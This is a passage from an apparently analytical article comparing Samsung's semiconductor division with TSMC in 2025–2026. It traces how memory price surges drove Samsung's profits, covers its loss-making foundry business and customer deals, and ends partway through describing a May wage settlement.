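| Q1 2019 | 1 | TSMC's margin was higher by 0.9 points |
| Q2 to Q4 2019 | 3 | Samsung's margin averaged about 20% |
| 2020 | 4 | TSMC made more profit over the year, on less revenue |
| Q1 to Q3 2021 | 3 | TSMC's margin was higher each time |
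| Q4 2021 to Q2 2022 | 3 | TSMC's margin was very probably higher |
| Q3 2022 to Q1 2024 | 7 | TSMC's revenue was higher |
| Q2 to Q4 2024 | 3 | Samsung's profit was too small for a margin like TSMC's |
| 2025 | 4 | Samsung's margin was far below TSMC's |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. An annual total, like the one for 2020, doesn't strictly rule out a single exceptional quarter. The evidence for late 2024 is indirect. Samsung as a whole earned only about 6.5 trillion won in the fourth quarter, a figure calculated from the growth it reported a year later.

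The three quarters from late 2021 to mid-2022 are the least certain, because Samsung had just come close and was still ahead on revenue. TSMC (2021) forecast a margin of 39% to 41% for the fourth quarter of 2021, so Samsung would have needed a margin at least a point above 38.1%, its best so far that year.

TSMC's margin then rose quickly, reaching 45.6% in the first quarter of 2022 and 49.1% in the second. TSMC (2022) reported second-quarter revenue of NT$534.14 billion, or roughly 22 trillion won. To match both that revenue and that margin, Samsung's chip division would have had to earn about 11 trillion won. Lee put the average quarterly profit for all of Samsung that year at a little over 10 trillion won.

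## Finding where the profit came from

Higher memory prices produced most of the profit that put Samsung's chip division ahead of TSMC. The DS division's revenue rose by about 37.8 trillion won between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. According to Saleem, memory revenue rose 101% to 74.8 trillion won, which implies about 37.2 trillion in the fourth quarter, close to Counterpoint's estimate of $26 billion. Memory therefore accounted for about 37.6 trillion won of the division's increase, and chip design and contract manufacturing added almost nothing.

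### Price, volume and product mix

A memory maker's revenue can grow because prices rise, it ships more memory, or its sales shift toward more expensive products. The industry counts shipments in bits rather than chips because some chips hold far more data than others. Revenue divided by bits shipped gives the average selling price, which Samsung and its rivals discuss on their earnings calls.

The average selling price combines two of these causes. Suppose a company sells 90 units of ordinary memory at $1 and 10 units of HBM at $3, an average of $1.20. If it sells 80 units of ordinary memory and 20 of HBM the next quarter, the average rises 17% to $1.40, even though neither price has changed.

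Samsung didn't publish separate first-quarter price changes for DRAM and NAND. The closest figure comes from the Chosun Daily, cited by TrendForce, which put the rise at nearly 90% for both. With no change in shipments, a 90% price rise would have increased memory revenue from 37.2 trillion won to 70.7 trillion. That leaves about 4.1 trillion won for changes in volume, product mix and the exchange rate, so higher prices account for roughly nine-tenths of the growth.

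This depends heavily on one newspaper's figure, and SK hynix reported smaller increases, of around 65% in its average DRAM price and 75% in its average NAND price, according to TrendForce's *Memory 1Q26 Price Surge* (2026). If Samsung's prices had risen by only 65%, its shipments would have had to grow by more than a fifth to produce the revenue it reported, which would be a lot for factories that were already full. Even then, the price rise alone would have added 24 trillion won, nearly two-thirds of the increase in revenue.

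Samsung's own figure fits the higher estimate better. In its full first-quarter report, the company said its average memory price was 146% above the 2025 average, or about two and a half times as high. Memory revenue was between 2.7 and 2.9 times its quarterly average for 2025, assuming that revenue in the second quarter of that year fell between the first and the third. So shipments were perhaps 11% to 19% above the 2025 average, and higher prices again accounted for most of the increase in revenue.

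A richer product mix, as in the HBM example, can explain only part of the rise in the average price, because ordinary products also became much more expensive. Samsung's phone and appliance division paid 107% more for mobile memory than its 2025 average. It listed Micron as a key supplier, so the increase was not just one part of Samsung overcharging another. Saleem cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that contract prices for LPDDR5, a type of phone memory, had tripled since early 2025.

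### Prices kept rising, but more slowly

Samsung began giving separate figures for DRAM and NAND in the second quarter, so the first row below has one figure for all memory. Changes are from the previous quarter.

| 2026 | DRAM price | DRAM shipments | NAND price | NAND shipments | Memory revenue, trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Nearly 90% | Small increase (calculated) | Nearly 90% | Small increase (calculated) | 74.8, up 101% |
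| Second quarter | Mid-40s % | Low teens % | High 60s % | Low single digits % | About 121, up 62% |
| Third quarter | About 20% | Low to mid single digits % | High teens % | Low to mid single digits % | 140.7, up 16% |

Samsung gave its second-quarter price and shipment figures on its July earnings call (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Together they imply that DRAM revenue rose by about 64% and NAND revenue by a little over 70%. Applying those rates to first-quarter revenue gives about 124 trillion won, within 3% of the actual total and as close as such rounded figures allow.

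Volume contributed more to DRAM growth in the second quarter than in the first. Samsung shipped over 10% more DRAM bits, beating its own forecast, while nearly all the growth in NAND still came from price. DRAM revenue also rose across the industry, by 59.5% that quarter, which TrendForce attributed to sharply higher contract prices, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

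Other published price figures for the quarter differ. The Next Web's *Samsung's Q2 profit jumps 19-fold to 89 trillion won* (2026) cited Citi Research's estimates that DRAM contract prices rose 44% and NAND prices 53%. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* put the DRAM rise at 30%. Citi's DRAM estimate matches the increase Samsung later reported, but its NAND estimate is about 15 percentage points too low.

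Product mix is a likely reason for that gap, because Citi estimated contract prices while Samsung reported an average over everything it sold. Samsung was shifting its NAND towards server solid-state drives, which it expected to make up more than 60% of its NAND sales in 2026, up more than 20 percentage points from the year before. If Citi's estimate was right for the same products, the change in mix added about 10% to Samsung's average NAND price. Citi's estimate may also have been too low.

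Reports of Samsung's October call disagree on how much its NAND prices rose in the third quarter. 이 (2026), in *AI 고점론 불식...삼성전자 "내년 실적, 올해 넘는다"*, a report by the Korean news agency Newspim, gives a rise in the high teens, while East Money's Chinese transcript gives nearly 10%. TrendForce estimates that Samsung's NAND revenue rose 21.4% in dollars, to $28 billion, according to udn's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026). Shipments rose by at most about 5%, so the price must have risen by at least 15%, and the Korean version is almost certainly right. The Korean expression for "high teens" is literally "late 10%", which would be easy to mistranslate.

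In the third quarter, price rises of about 20% and slightly higher shipments should have lifted memory revenue by around 23%, but Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom lässt Samsungs Umsatz und Gewinn explodieren* (2026) gives an increase of 16%. Most of the difference is due to the exchange rate, because memory buyers mostly pay in dollars and the dollar weakened against the won. Samsung said currency movements had cut the company's operating profit by about 10 trillion won compared with the second quarter, mainly in its component businesses. If nearly all of that came off memory revenue, memory revenue would have grown by about 24% without the currency effect.

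Currency movements had added 1.8 trillion won to operating profit in the first quarter, according to Quartr's *Samsung Electronics (005930) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and 3.1 trillion in the second. These amounts were small next to the gain from memory prices. Three quarters of compounded increases took Samsung's average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 to about 3.3 times its level in the last quarter of 2025, and its average NAND price to about 3.8 times.

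Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) attributed the slower rises to more long-term supply contracts and weaker demand from phone and PC makers, who were struggling with the cost of memory.

### Why nearly all of a price rise becomes profit

When a memory maker raises its prices, its revenue grows at almost no extra cost, as it did for the hypothetical factory that charged $19 a chip instead of $10. Shipping more chips also raises revenue, but it requires processing more silicon wafers and eventually building more factories.

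The DS division's accounts are close to a textbook case. The table below uses the midpoint of the analysts' range for fourth-quarter operating profit.

| Trillion won | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 43.9 | 81.7 | +37.8 |
| Costs | 27.4 | 28.0 | +0.6 |
| Operating profit | 16.5 (estimate) | 53.7 | +37.2 |

Revenue nearly doubled while costs rose by about 2%. The division kept about 98 won of every 100 won of extra revenue as operating profit.

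The fourth-quarter profit is the least certain figure in this calculation, but other figures limit how wrong it can be. Samsung's total profit that quarter was 20.07 trillion won. Its phone and network business made 1.9 trillion of that, judging by the increase that Saleem reports for the following quarter. That leaves 18.2 trillion for chips, screens, car electronics, televisions and appliances. Even if the chip division had earned all of that, its profit would have risen by 35.5 trillion won, or 94% of the added revenue.

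Samsung records the same depreciation on its factories whether DRAM prices are high or low. Staff costs don't automatically follow memory prices either, although they can catch up when workers share in the profits. Samsung recorded no performance bonus in the first quarter. Charging one at the rate it later used, about 10.5% of operating profit, would lower the share of added revenue kept as profit to roughly 84%.

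SK hynix's results show the effect of price more clearly because its shipments didn't grow. In the first quarter it sold about as many bits of DRAM as in the previous quarter and about 10% fewer bits of NAND. Its revenue still rose 60%, from 32.8 trillion won to 52.6 trillion, and its operating margin of 71.5% implies that its operating profit nearly doubled, from 19.2 trillion won to 37.6 trillion. About 93% of the added revenue therefore became operating profit.

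High fixed costs also make memory profits very hard to forecast. Digital Today reported that Hana Securities had predicted a first-quarter profit of 35.3 trillion won for Samsung's chip division, with 27.2 trillion from DRAM and 8.8 trillion from NAND. The actual profit was 18.4 trillion higher. Securities firms had expected prices to rise about 60% for DRAM and 55% for NAND, about 30 percentage points less than the reported increase. On 37.2 trillion won of memory revenue, an extra 30 points adds about 11 trillion won, nearly all of it profit. That would explain more than half of Hana's error, if Hana assumed similar prices.

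### How much came from HBM

In the first quarter, conventional DRAM brought in 48.8 trillion won, NAND 22.7 trillion and HBM only 3.3 trillion, according to *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026), an analysis published by S&P Global. These figures don't support the common explanation that Samsung's profits came from selling HBM to Nvidia.

HBM sales of 3.3 trillion won would account for less than 9% of the increase in memory revenue, even if Samsung had sold no HBM in the previous quarter. They would account for only about 6% of the chip division's operating profit, even if the HBM had cost nothing to make. HBM would still be a minor direct source of the profit if Rupani's figure were off by a factor of two.

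HBM was also less profitable than conventional DRAM, as Samsung acknowledged in April, partly because annual contracts had fixed its price before the surge. Samsung said those contracts allow for the time it takes to add capacity (Im, 2026, *Samsung Electronics*).

The other part of the explanation is that HBM takes up more of the wafer per bit than ordinary DRAM, because each chip needs room for the vertical connections that run through the stack. A memory maker with full factories therefore has to compare what each product earns per wafer rather than per chip.

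Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wafer yields either 300 units of conventional DRAM at $8 each or 100 units of HBM at $30 each. The HBM wafer brings in $3,000 and the conventional one $2,400, so HBM is the better use of a wafer if processing costs are similar. Then the conventional price rises 90%, to $15.20, while an annual contract keeps the HBM price fixed. The conventional wafer now brings in $4,560, about 50% more than the HBM wafer, even though HBM still sells for about twice as much per unit.

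By July, HBM was probably no longer the most profitable part of Samsung's memory business, though The Next Web still described it that way. Samsung had already said it wasn't, and the company's average DRAM price had since risen by about another 45%, while HBM prices were supposed to be fixed for the year.

The same difference in contracts may explain why SK hynix's DRAM prices rose less than Samsung's reportedly did. SK hynix was ahead of Samsung in HBM and had a smaller DRAM business overall, so a larger share of its sales was probably tied to annual prices. If so, Samsung's weakness in HBM, which had worried its investors for years, helped its revenue growth in early 2026.

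HBM helped Samsung less through its own sales than by making conventional chips scarce. Daily Sabah's *Samsung chip income soars nearly 50-fold for record quarterly profit* reported that making more HBM squeezed their supply. In the invented example, every 100 units of HBM meant 300 fewer units of conventional DRAM. Demand was rising at the same time, because data center companies also wanted ordinary server memory and solid-state drives. It is reasonable to attribute the profit to AI, but much less reasonable to attribute it to HBM specifically.

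HBM's direct contribution grew later in the year. Sales of HBM4 more than tripled in the third quarter and made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. TrendForce credited HBM4 with raising Samsung's average DRAM price that quarter, according to udn's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Some of the 20% increase therefore came from a change in product mix, as in the earlier example where no customer paid more. Calculating how much would require Samsung's HBM revenue for the quarter and the change in its like-for-like prices.

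### Samsung's claim of technological leadership

In its April results, Samsung gave two reasons for the memory business's record: its technological leadership and higher average selling prices. It mentioned its sales of high-value AI products before industry-wide price increases, which it called "also a contributing factor". Analysts quoted in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics posts 66% semiconductor operating margin in Q1* (2026) likewise cited rising commodity prices, the start of HBM4 production and demand for high-value products, without saying how much each contributed.

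The order in which Samsung's statement lists the causes is hard to defend for that quarter. Technology could have lifted revenue by letting Samsung ship more bits or sell better products, but volume, mix and currency together added only about 4 trillion won if prices rose 90%. Samsung began shipping HBM4, which it presented as its main technical achievement, in volume in February, so it was on sale for less than two months of the quarter. SK hynix made a higher margin in the same market.

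This split may give technology too little credit, because Samsung needed competitive server memory to benefit from the shortage as much as it did. A memory maker can charge data center companies the high market price only if its chips pass those companies' tests, and a newer manufacturing process fits more bits on each wafer. But SK hynix and Micron also had competitive memory, and so did Samsung in 2023, when its chip division lost money all year. Samsung's technology therefore doesn't explain why the profits came in 2026.

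Samsung made a similar argument in October, when it attributed its third-quarter record to a product mix focused on AI and higher HBM4 sales while capacity was limited, according to 이 in *삼성전자 3분기 영업익 107조·반도체 106조, 전분기比 20% 증가*. This was more convincing than in April because prices were rising more slowly and HBM4 sales had taken off. Yet Samsung's DRAM revenue grew 19.4% in dollars, less than the industry's 24.5%, and its market share slipped to 37.8%. SK hynix, its closest rival, had the largest price increase of the three big makers and grew 43.4%, so any advantage Samsung's technology gave it that quarter wasn't enough to keep up.

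### How TSMC's growth differed

TSMC also has expensive factories and keeps most of any extra revenue as profit. In the first quarter of 2026, its operating profit was 62% higher than a year earlier, when its operating margin was 48.5%, and its revenue was about 35% higher. About 85% of the added revenue became profit. So the two companies' costs behave broadly similarly, and the main difference is where the added revenue came from.

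A foundry grows mostly by processing more wafers and by moving customers to newer processes, where it can charge more per wafer. It can also raise prices, but there is no spot market to push them up by 90% in three months. TSMC's revenue rose only about 6% from the previous quarter, including any price increases. The company cited fuller factories, lower costs and a better exchange rate as reasons for the rise in its gross margin.

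At the previous quarter's prices, the memory Samsung sold for 74.8 trillion won that quarter would have brought in only about 39.4 trillion, roughly 6% more than its memory revenue the quarter before. With costs unchanged, the DS division's revenue and profit would each have been about 35 trillion won lower, which would have greatly changed the comparison with TSMC.

| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue, trillion won | Operating profit, trillion won | Operating margin |
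|---|---|---|---|
| DS division, actual | 81.7 | 53.7 | 65.7% |
| DS division, without a 90% price rise | 46.3 | 18.3 | 40% |
| DS division, without a 65% price rise | 52.2 | 24.2 | 46% |
| TSMC | 52.6 | 30.5 | 58.1% |

Without the price rise, Samsung would have trailed TSMC on all three measures, as it had the quarter before. This holds even if memory prices rose 65% rather than 90%, although the two companies' revenues would then be almost level. Samsung also shipped somewhat more memory and improved its products, but one quarter's price increase was enough to move it from clearly behind TSMC to clearly ahead.

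## Separating memory from contract chipmaking

Samsung competes directly with TSMC only in contract manufacturing, which brought in about 6% of the DS division's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Memory accounted for 74.8 trillion of the division's 81.7 trillion won. The remaining 6.9 trillion won, about $4.7 billion, includes chip design as well as contract manufacturing and was roughly an eighth of TSMC's revenue.

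System LSI, the design business, competes with companies like Qualcomm, not with TSMC, which doesn't design chips for sale. Qualcomm supplied the processors for all of Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, according to 이 in *삼성 파운드리, 스마트폰에서 AI로 중심 이동…내년 HPC 매출 50% 돌파*.

The 6% figure relies on TrendForce's estimates for Samsung's foundry alone. They imply first-quarter revenue of about $3.2 billion, or 4.7 trillion won, about an eleventh of TSMC's. Subtracting that from the 6.9 trillion won wouldn't give System LSI's revenue, because the foundry makes chips for System LSI and the memory business, and those sales probably cancel out in the division's total.

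Leaving out Samsung's two smaller chip businesses widens its lead over TSMC in profit and margin, because memory alone had a margin of about 74%. But in contract manufacturing alone, TSMC had eleven times Samsung's revenue and a high margin, while Samsung's foundry probably lost money.

### How much Foundry and System LSI lose

Samsung doesn't publish profits for either business, so every figure for their losses is an outside estimate. The table below draws on Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker, as reported in IT之家's *HBM4 基片 4nm 工艺需求增长带动，曝三星晶圆代工 2026 亏损同比收窄 41.8%* (2026); unnamed brokers cited by 이; and local reports cited in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production*. The last two rows subtract the division's profit from estimates of memory's profit by 박 in the Herald Business and by analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics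 1st Korean firm to top $80 bil* (2026), respectively.

| Estimate | Covers | Period | Operating loss, trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reports | Foundry | Each quarter since 2022 | About 1 ($674 million) |
| Kiwoom Securities | Foundry and System LSI | 2025 | 6.74 |
| Kiwoom Securities | Foundry and System LSI | 2026 | 3.92 |
| Unnamed brokers | Foundry and System LSI | 2026 | 6 to 8 |
| Unnamed brokers | Foundry and System LSI | 2027 | 4 to 5 |
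| Implied by 박's memory estimate | Foundry and System LSI | Q1 2026 | About 1.3 |
| Implied by analysts' memory estimate | Foundry and System LSI | Q3 2026 | About 3.5 |

The third-quarter figure is the least certain. Analysts put memory's profit at around 110 trillion won three weeks before Samsung reported a profit of 106.5 trillion for the whole division. A 1% error in their estimate would change the implied loss of about 3.5 trillion won by 1.1 trillion, or nearly a third. *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* (고, 2026), published after the results, has the same round number in its headline.

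A bigger loss in the third quarter than in the first is plausible, even if business was improving. Samsung recorded no performance bonuses in the first quarter, and *삼성 파운드리·LSI 흑자전환 난망···경영진도 보수적으로 본다* (고, 2026) lists a new bonus scheme among the reasons for the continuing losses. Together, the two implied quarterly losses already exceed Kiwoom's forecast for all of 2026, so the other brokers' range of 6 to 8 trillion looks more likely.

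TrendForce was more optimistic, estimating that the foundry, excluding System LSI, had returned to profit in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Samsung then said that the foundry's earnings had fallen in the first quarter for seasonal reasons, and the Chosun Daily, cited by TrendForce, reported that the foundry and System LSI were both losing money. The foundry may have made a small profit for one quarter and then returned to a loss.

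In April, Asianet Newsable cited industry sources who said Samsung had brought forward its internal break-even target for the foundry from 2027 to the fourth quarter of 2026. By June, according to 고, management thought breaking even would be difficult for the two businesses even in 2027 and hinted at 2028. Samsung gave no date when it reported its third-quarter results in October.

Samsung can afford to wait for its foundry to improve because the implied first-quarter loss was only about 2% of memory's profit. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (2026) argues that memory profits have given the foundry years to improve, which an independent foundry wouldn't have had.

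### Samsung's shrinking share of the foundry market

In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market and Samsung had 5.9%, according to TrendForce figures reported by 聯合新聞網. TSMC's foundry revenue was $40.19 billion and Samsung's was $3.26 billion. China's SMIC was close behind Samsung, with $3 billion and a share of 5.4%.

Samsung's share of the foundry market was 12.4% at the start of 2023. Since then, its foundry revenue has stayed between about $2.9 billion and $3.8 billion a quarter while the market has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's foundry revenue rose 1.8%, while the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries rose 11.5%. SMIC's revenue grew 20%, cutting Samsung's lead over it from about $700 million to $260 million. Another quarter of similar growth at both companies would put SMIC in second place.

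The trend was the same for 2025 as a whole. As AI companies spent heavily on processors, TSMC's revenue rose 36.1% to $122.5 billion and Samsung's foundry revenue fell 3.9% to $12.6 billion. So Samsung's chip division overtook TSMC on revenue and profit while losing ground to it in contract chipmaking.

### Why some chip rankings leave TSMC out

Some rankings of the world's largest chip companies put Samsung near the top but don't list TSMC, because they leave out foundries to avoid counting the same chip twice.

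Suppose a foundry charges a designer $300 to manufacture a processor, and the designer sells it to a data center for $1,000. The two companies report $1,300 of revenue between them, but the data center paid only $1,000. A researcher measuring the whole chip market, or each company's share of it, therefore counts only the $1,000. Such a ranking excludes TSMC because it makes chips for other companies to sell, but includes Samsung's memory business, which designs, makes and sells its own. It also includes Nvidia and any of Apple's other suppliers that sell chips under their own names.

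This method doesn't remove all double counting. When Samsung sells HBM to Nvidia, Nvidia includes the cost of that memory in the price of its AI processors, so the HBM can appear in both companies' revenue.

A ranking that excludes foundries leaves out TSMC, so Samsung's first place in it can't show that Samsung has overtaken TSMC. Comparing the two companies' accounts directly avoids double counting because it doesn't add their revenues together.

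### Orders, agreements and talks

The case for a recovery at Samsung's foundry rests on a long list of customers, but they have committed themselves to very different degrees.

| Customer | Product | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's memory business | HBM4 base dies, 4 nanometers | In production |
| System LSI | Exynos phone processors, 2 nanometers | In production |
| Tesla | AI6 processor, 2 nanometers | Signed contract worth $16.5 billion, running to 2033 |
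| Tesla | AI5 processor, 2 nanometers | Design reportedly finished; production shared with TSMC |
| Nvidia | AI inference chips, 4 nanometers | Reported order |
| Anthropic and Tenstorrent | AI chips | Reported orders |
| Broadcom | Communications chips, 2 nanometers and below | Memorandum of understanding |
| AMD | Future processors | Talks |
| Apple | Undisclosed | Reportedly exploratory talks |

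The first two customers are other parts of Samsung. The base-die work is growing quickly because every stack of HBM4 needs one, and Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled in the third quarter. According to 권, Samsung said the yield on these dies (the share that work) was the best its foundry had achieved so early in production. That is good evidence of technical progress, but much weaker evidence that Samsung can win customers from TSMC, since its memory business had an obvious reason to choose its own foundry.

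The foundry's pricing is stronger evidence. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Samsung's 4-nanometer line in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, had been running at full capacity since late 2025, and that in July the company raised prices by 10% to 15% for Chinese and American customers. Base dies also help pricing, because they fill the factory and Samsung no longer has to accept cheap outside orders to keep it busy. Since a foundry, like a memory maker, has high fixed costs, full lines and higher prices should both reduce its losses.

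The evidence for 2-nanometer chips is more about future business. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many projects in 2026 as in 2025, but the number of projects doesn't show how many chips each customer will buy. Customers also have to finish their designs before the foundry can start mass production. A Samsung official said that the AI chip orders the foundry had already won would enter production around the end of 2026 and bring in substantial revenue from 2027.

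Yield will affect how much of that work is profitable. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and has room for 100 chips. Each good chip costs $182 if 55 work and $118 if 85 do. Tom's Hardware put Samsung's 2-nanometer yield near 55%, and Asianet Newsable gave industry estimates of 50% to 60%, compared with a reported 80% to 90% at TSMC. CNews reported a more recent Samsung figure of about 80%, which it attributed to technology media. If that is right, Samsung has closed most of the gap, but it hasn't published a figure that would settle the question.

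The Broadcom agreement is the largest by value and one of the least certain. Evertiq's *Samsung, Broadcom expand collaboration across memory, foundry tech* (2026) reports that the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding in July for work they expect to be worth more than $200 billion through 2030. A memorandum usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. The total covers both memory and contract manufacturing, with no published split. Over five years, it comes to about $40 billion a year, more than three times the foundry's 2025 revenue. Most of it must therefore be memory, unless Samsung expects its foundry to become several times larger.

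Samsung is also using scarce memory to interest customers in its foundry. In March, it agreed to supply AMD with more HBM4 and to explore with AMD whether it could manufacture the company's next generation of chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Samsung Flexes Memory Muscle in Brawl with Heavyweight TSMC for Foundry Business* (2026). In June, the two companies were still discussing production that would start in 2028. Companies that need memory have a good reason to discuss foundry work with Samsung, whatever they think of its foundry, but the tactic may work less well once memory is easier to buy.

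### Tesla and the Taylor plant

Tesla's contract for the AI6 is the firmest large outside commitment on the list. Samsung is to make the chip at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. The contract averages about $2.1 billion a year over eight years, or about 16% of the foundry's 2025 revenue. That would help Samsung considerably, but the contract's full eight-year value is less than half of TSMC's revenue for one quarter of 2026.

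Samsung is also making a version of Tesla's AI5 chip. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, reported in July that the design was complete, citing industry officials and a LinkedIn post that a Samsung engineer later deleted. TSMC will also make the AI5, while Samsung is expected to be the only manufacturer of the AI6, according to Kim, in *Samsung gears up for Tesla AI5 chip production*. Because both companies will make the AI5, it could show how their processes compare on nearly the same product. Tesla's split of the orders would offer some evidence, though it would also depend on price and available capacity.

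Samsung broke ground at Taylor in late 2022, but the $37 billion project fell almost two years behind schedule. Tom's Hardware says reports at the time attributed the delay to a lack of committed customers and poor yields. Samsung began moving equipment into the plant in April 2026 and is aiming for about 50,000 wafers a month.

Reports disagree on when trial production would start. In September, CNews expected it in late September or early October. According to 이, at the end of October the clean room was operating, Samsung was installing equipment, and preparations for the production line were on schedule, with the plant due to start running at the end of the year. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026), published in November, fits that timetable. CNews and Free Press Journal both expect mass production in 2027. Tom's Hardware expects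 large volumes of the AI6 only late that year, after a delay of about six months.

CNews reported that Samsung would start building a second plant at Taylor before the end of 2026 and finish it by 2030. In October, however, Samsung said only that it was considering additional plants, and gave no location or schedule.

### What improved in the third quarter

*Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry increased its revenue and earnings in the third quarter because of base dies, more sales of advanced chips and new orders. Samsung called the improvement in earnings substantial, but didn't say whether the foundry had made a profit. Brokers assumed that the foundry and System LSI were still losing money.

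The improvement is hard to see in the division's revenue. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of the 147.1 trillion won, leaving 6.4 trillion for everything else, compared with 6.9 trillion in the first quarter. Much of the decline comes from the stronger won. At the exchange rate 송 used in early October, 6.4 trillion won was about $4.6 billion, almost the same as the first quarter's $4.7 billion. The 6.4 trillion may also exclude base dies, if Samsung cancels out sales between parts of the division, and System LSI's sales may have fallen. So foundry revenue could have grown, but there is no sign yet of a large rise in sales to outside customers.

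Samsung expects its foundry business to grow faster. It forecast that revenue would rise by at least 10% in the fourth quarter, both from the previous quarter and from a year earlier, and that demand for its processes at 8 nanometers and below would far exceed capacity in 2027. It also expects high-performance computing, which includes AI and data center chips, to grow from 28% of foundry revenue in 2026 to more than 50% in 2027. The share was 5% in 2017, when Samsung made the foundry a separate business.

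Industry and broker forecasts reported by 이 are lower, at 27 to 28 trillion won in combined revenue for Foundry and System LSI in 2026 and 31 to 34 trillion in 2027. Even 34 trillion won, for a full year and including chip design, is well below TSMC's revenue of 52.6 trillion won in the first three months of 2026.

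## Repeating the comparison for the second and third quarters of 2026

Samsung's chip division widened its lead over TSMC on revenue, operating profit and operating margin in both the second and third quarters of 2026. By the third quarter, it had more than twice TSMC's revenue and more than 2.5 times its operating profit. The margin is harder to interpret because a wage settlement in May put bonuses for first-quarter work into the second-quarter accounts.

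### Three quarters in one table

In the second quarter, the DS division made an operating profit of 89.2 trillion won on revenue of 127.5 trillion, Samsung (2026) reported. In the third quarter, it made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, according to 이. TSMC (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $40.20 billion and an operating margin of 60.3%, which implies an operating profit of about $24.2 billion. In the third quarter, TSMC made an operating profit of $27.40 billion on revenue of $46.72 billion, a margin of 58.7%, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026).

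The table converts all of Samsung's results at 1,464 won to the dollar, the first quarter's average, so that changes in the exchange rate don't look like changes in the two businesses. The won moved a lot during the year. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Posts 89.4 Trillion Won in Operating Profit, Surpassing NVIDIA* (2026) used about 1,530 to the dollar in early July, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors* used about 1,336 in late October.

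| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS revenue, trillion won | 81.7 | 127.5 | 147.1 |
| DS operating profit, trillion won | 53.7 | 89.2 | 106.5 |
| DS revenue | $55.8 billion | $87.1 billion | $100.5 billion |
| TSMC revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| **DS revenue lead** | $19.9 billion | $46.9 billion | $53.8 billion |
| DS operating profit | $36.7 billion | $60.9 billion | $72.7 billion |
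| TSMC operating profit | $20.9 billion | $24.2 billion | $27.4 billion |
| **DS profit lead** | $15.8 billion | $36.7 billion | $45.3 billion |
| DS operating margin | 65.7% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| TSMC operating margin | 58.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| **DS margin lead, points** | 7.6 | 9.7 | 13.7 |

The leads are calculated from unrounded figures. The third-quarter leads would be $49.4 billion in revenue and $42.2 billion in profit at 1,530 won to the dollar, or $63.4 billion and $52.3 billion at 1,336. Even at 1,530 won, both leads are more than double those of the first quarter.

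The revenue gap widened mostly in the second quarter, when the DS division's revenue rose 56% and TSMC's rose 12%. In the third quarter, the two grew at nearly the same rate, 15% in won for the DS division and 16% in dollars for TSMC. The gap still widened because the DS division started from a much larger base. At a fixed exchange rate, its revenue was about 2.2 times TSMC's in both quarters.

TSMC did at least as well as it had forecast in both quarters. For the second quarter, it had forecast revenue of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion and a margin of 56.5% to 58.5%, and it reached the top of one range and beat the other. It beat both of its third-quarter forecasts. Its margin still fell by 1.6 points in the third quarter, which accounts for about two-fifths of that quarter's increase in Samsung's margin lead. Its gross margin fell by a similar 1.3 points, mainly because of the cost of starting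 up 2-nanometer production, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

The Business Times' *Samsung posts over 250-fold rise in Q2 chip profit* reports a larger multiple than the first quarter's 49-fold rise, again because the division's profit a year earlier was so small, at less than 0.4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2025.

Internal sales don't explain the third-quarter lead either. The four divisions' revenues add up to 211.5 trillion won, 16.2 trillion more than the company's total because of sales between divisions. The worst case assumes that the DS division made all of these sales and should have charged nothing for the chips. Its profit would then be 90.3 trillion won on revenue of 130.9 trillion, a margin of 69.0%. That is still more than ten points above TSMC's margin, whereas the same test reduced the first-quarter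 lead to about two points.

### The May wage settlement

Samsung's existing bonus scheme capped chip workers' bonuses at half their annual salary. According to Song (2026), in *‘89 Trillion Won Surplus’ vs. ‘First Deficit’*, discontent at Samsung grew because SK hynix had already promised its staff a fixed share of operating profit with no cap. The union threatened to strike, and an opinion column in Segye Ilbo says it was prepared to stop the factories. A stoppage would have been very expensive, since the DS division's revenue averaged about 0.9 trillion won a day in the first quarter and 1.4 trillion in the second. The column, which sympathizes with Samsung's small shareholders, says the company all but surrendered.

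The two sides settled in May. Samsung kept the old bonus and added a special one for the DS division, worth 10.5% of the division's operating profit. Segye Ilbo's *삼성 반도체 성과급 7억5000만원의 함정…바로 퇴사하면 얼마 받을까* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The whole division shares 40% of the money, and the other 60% depends on the results of each business within it. Individual payments have no cap.
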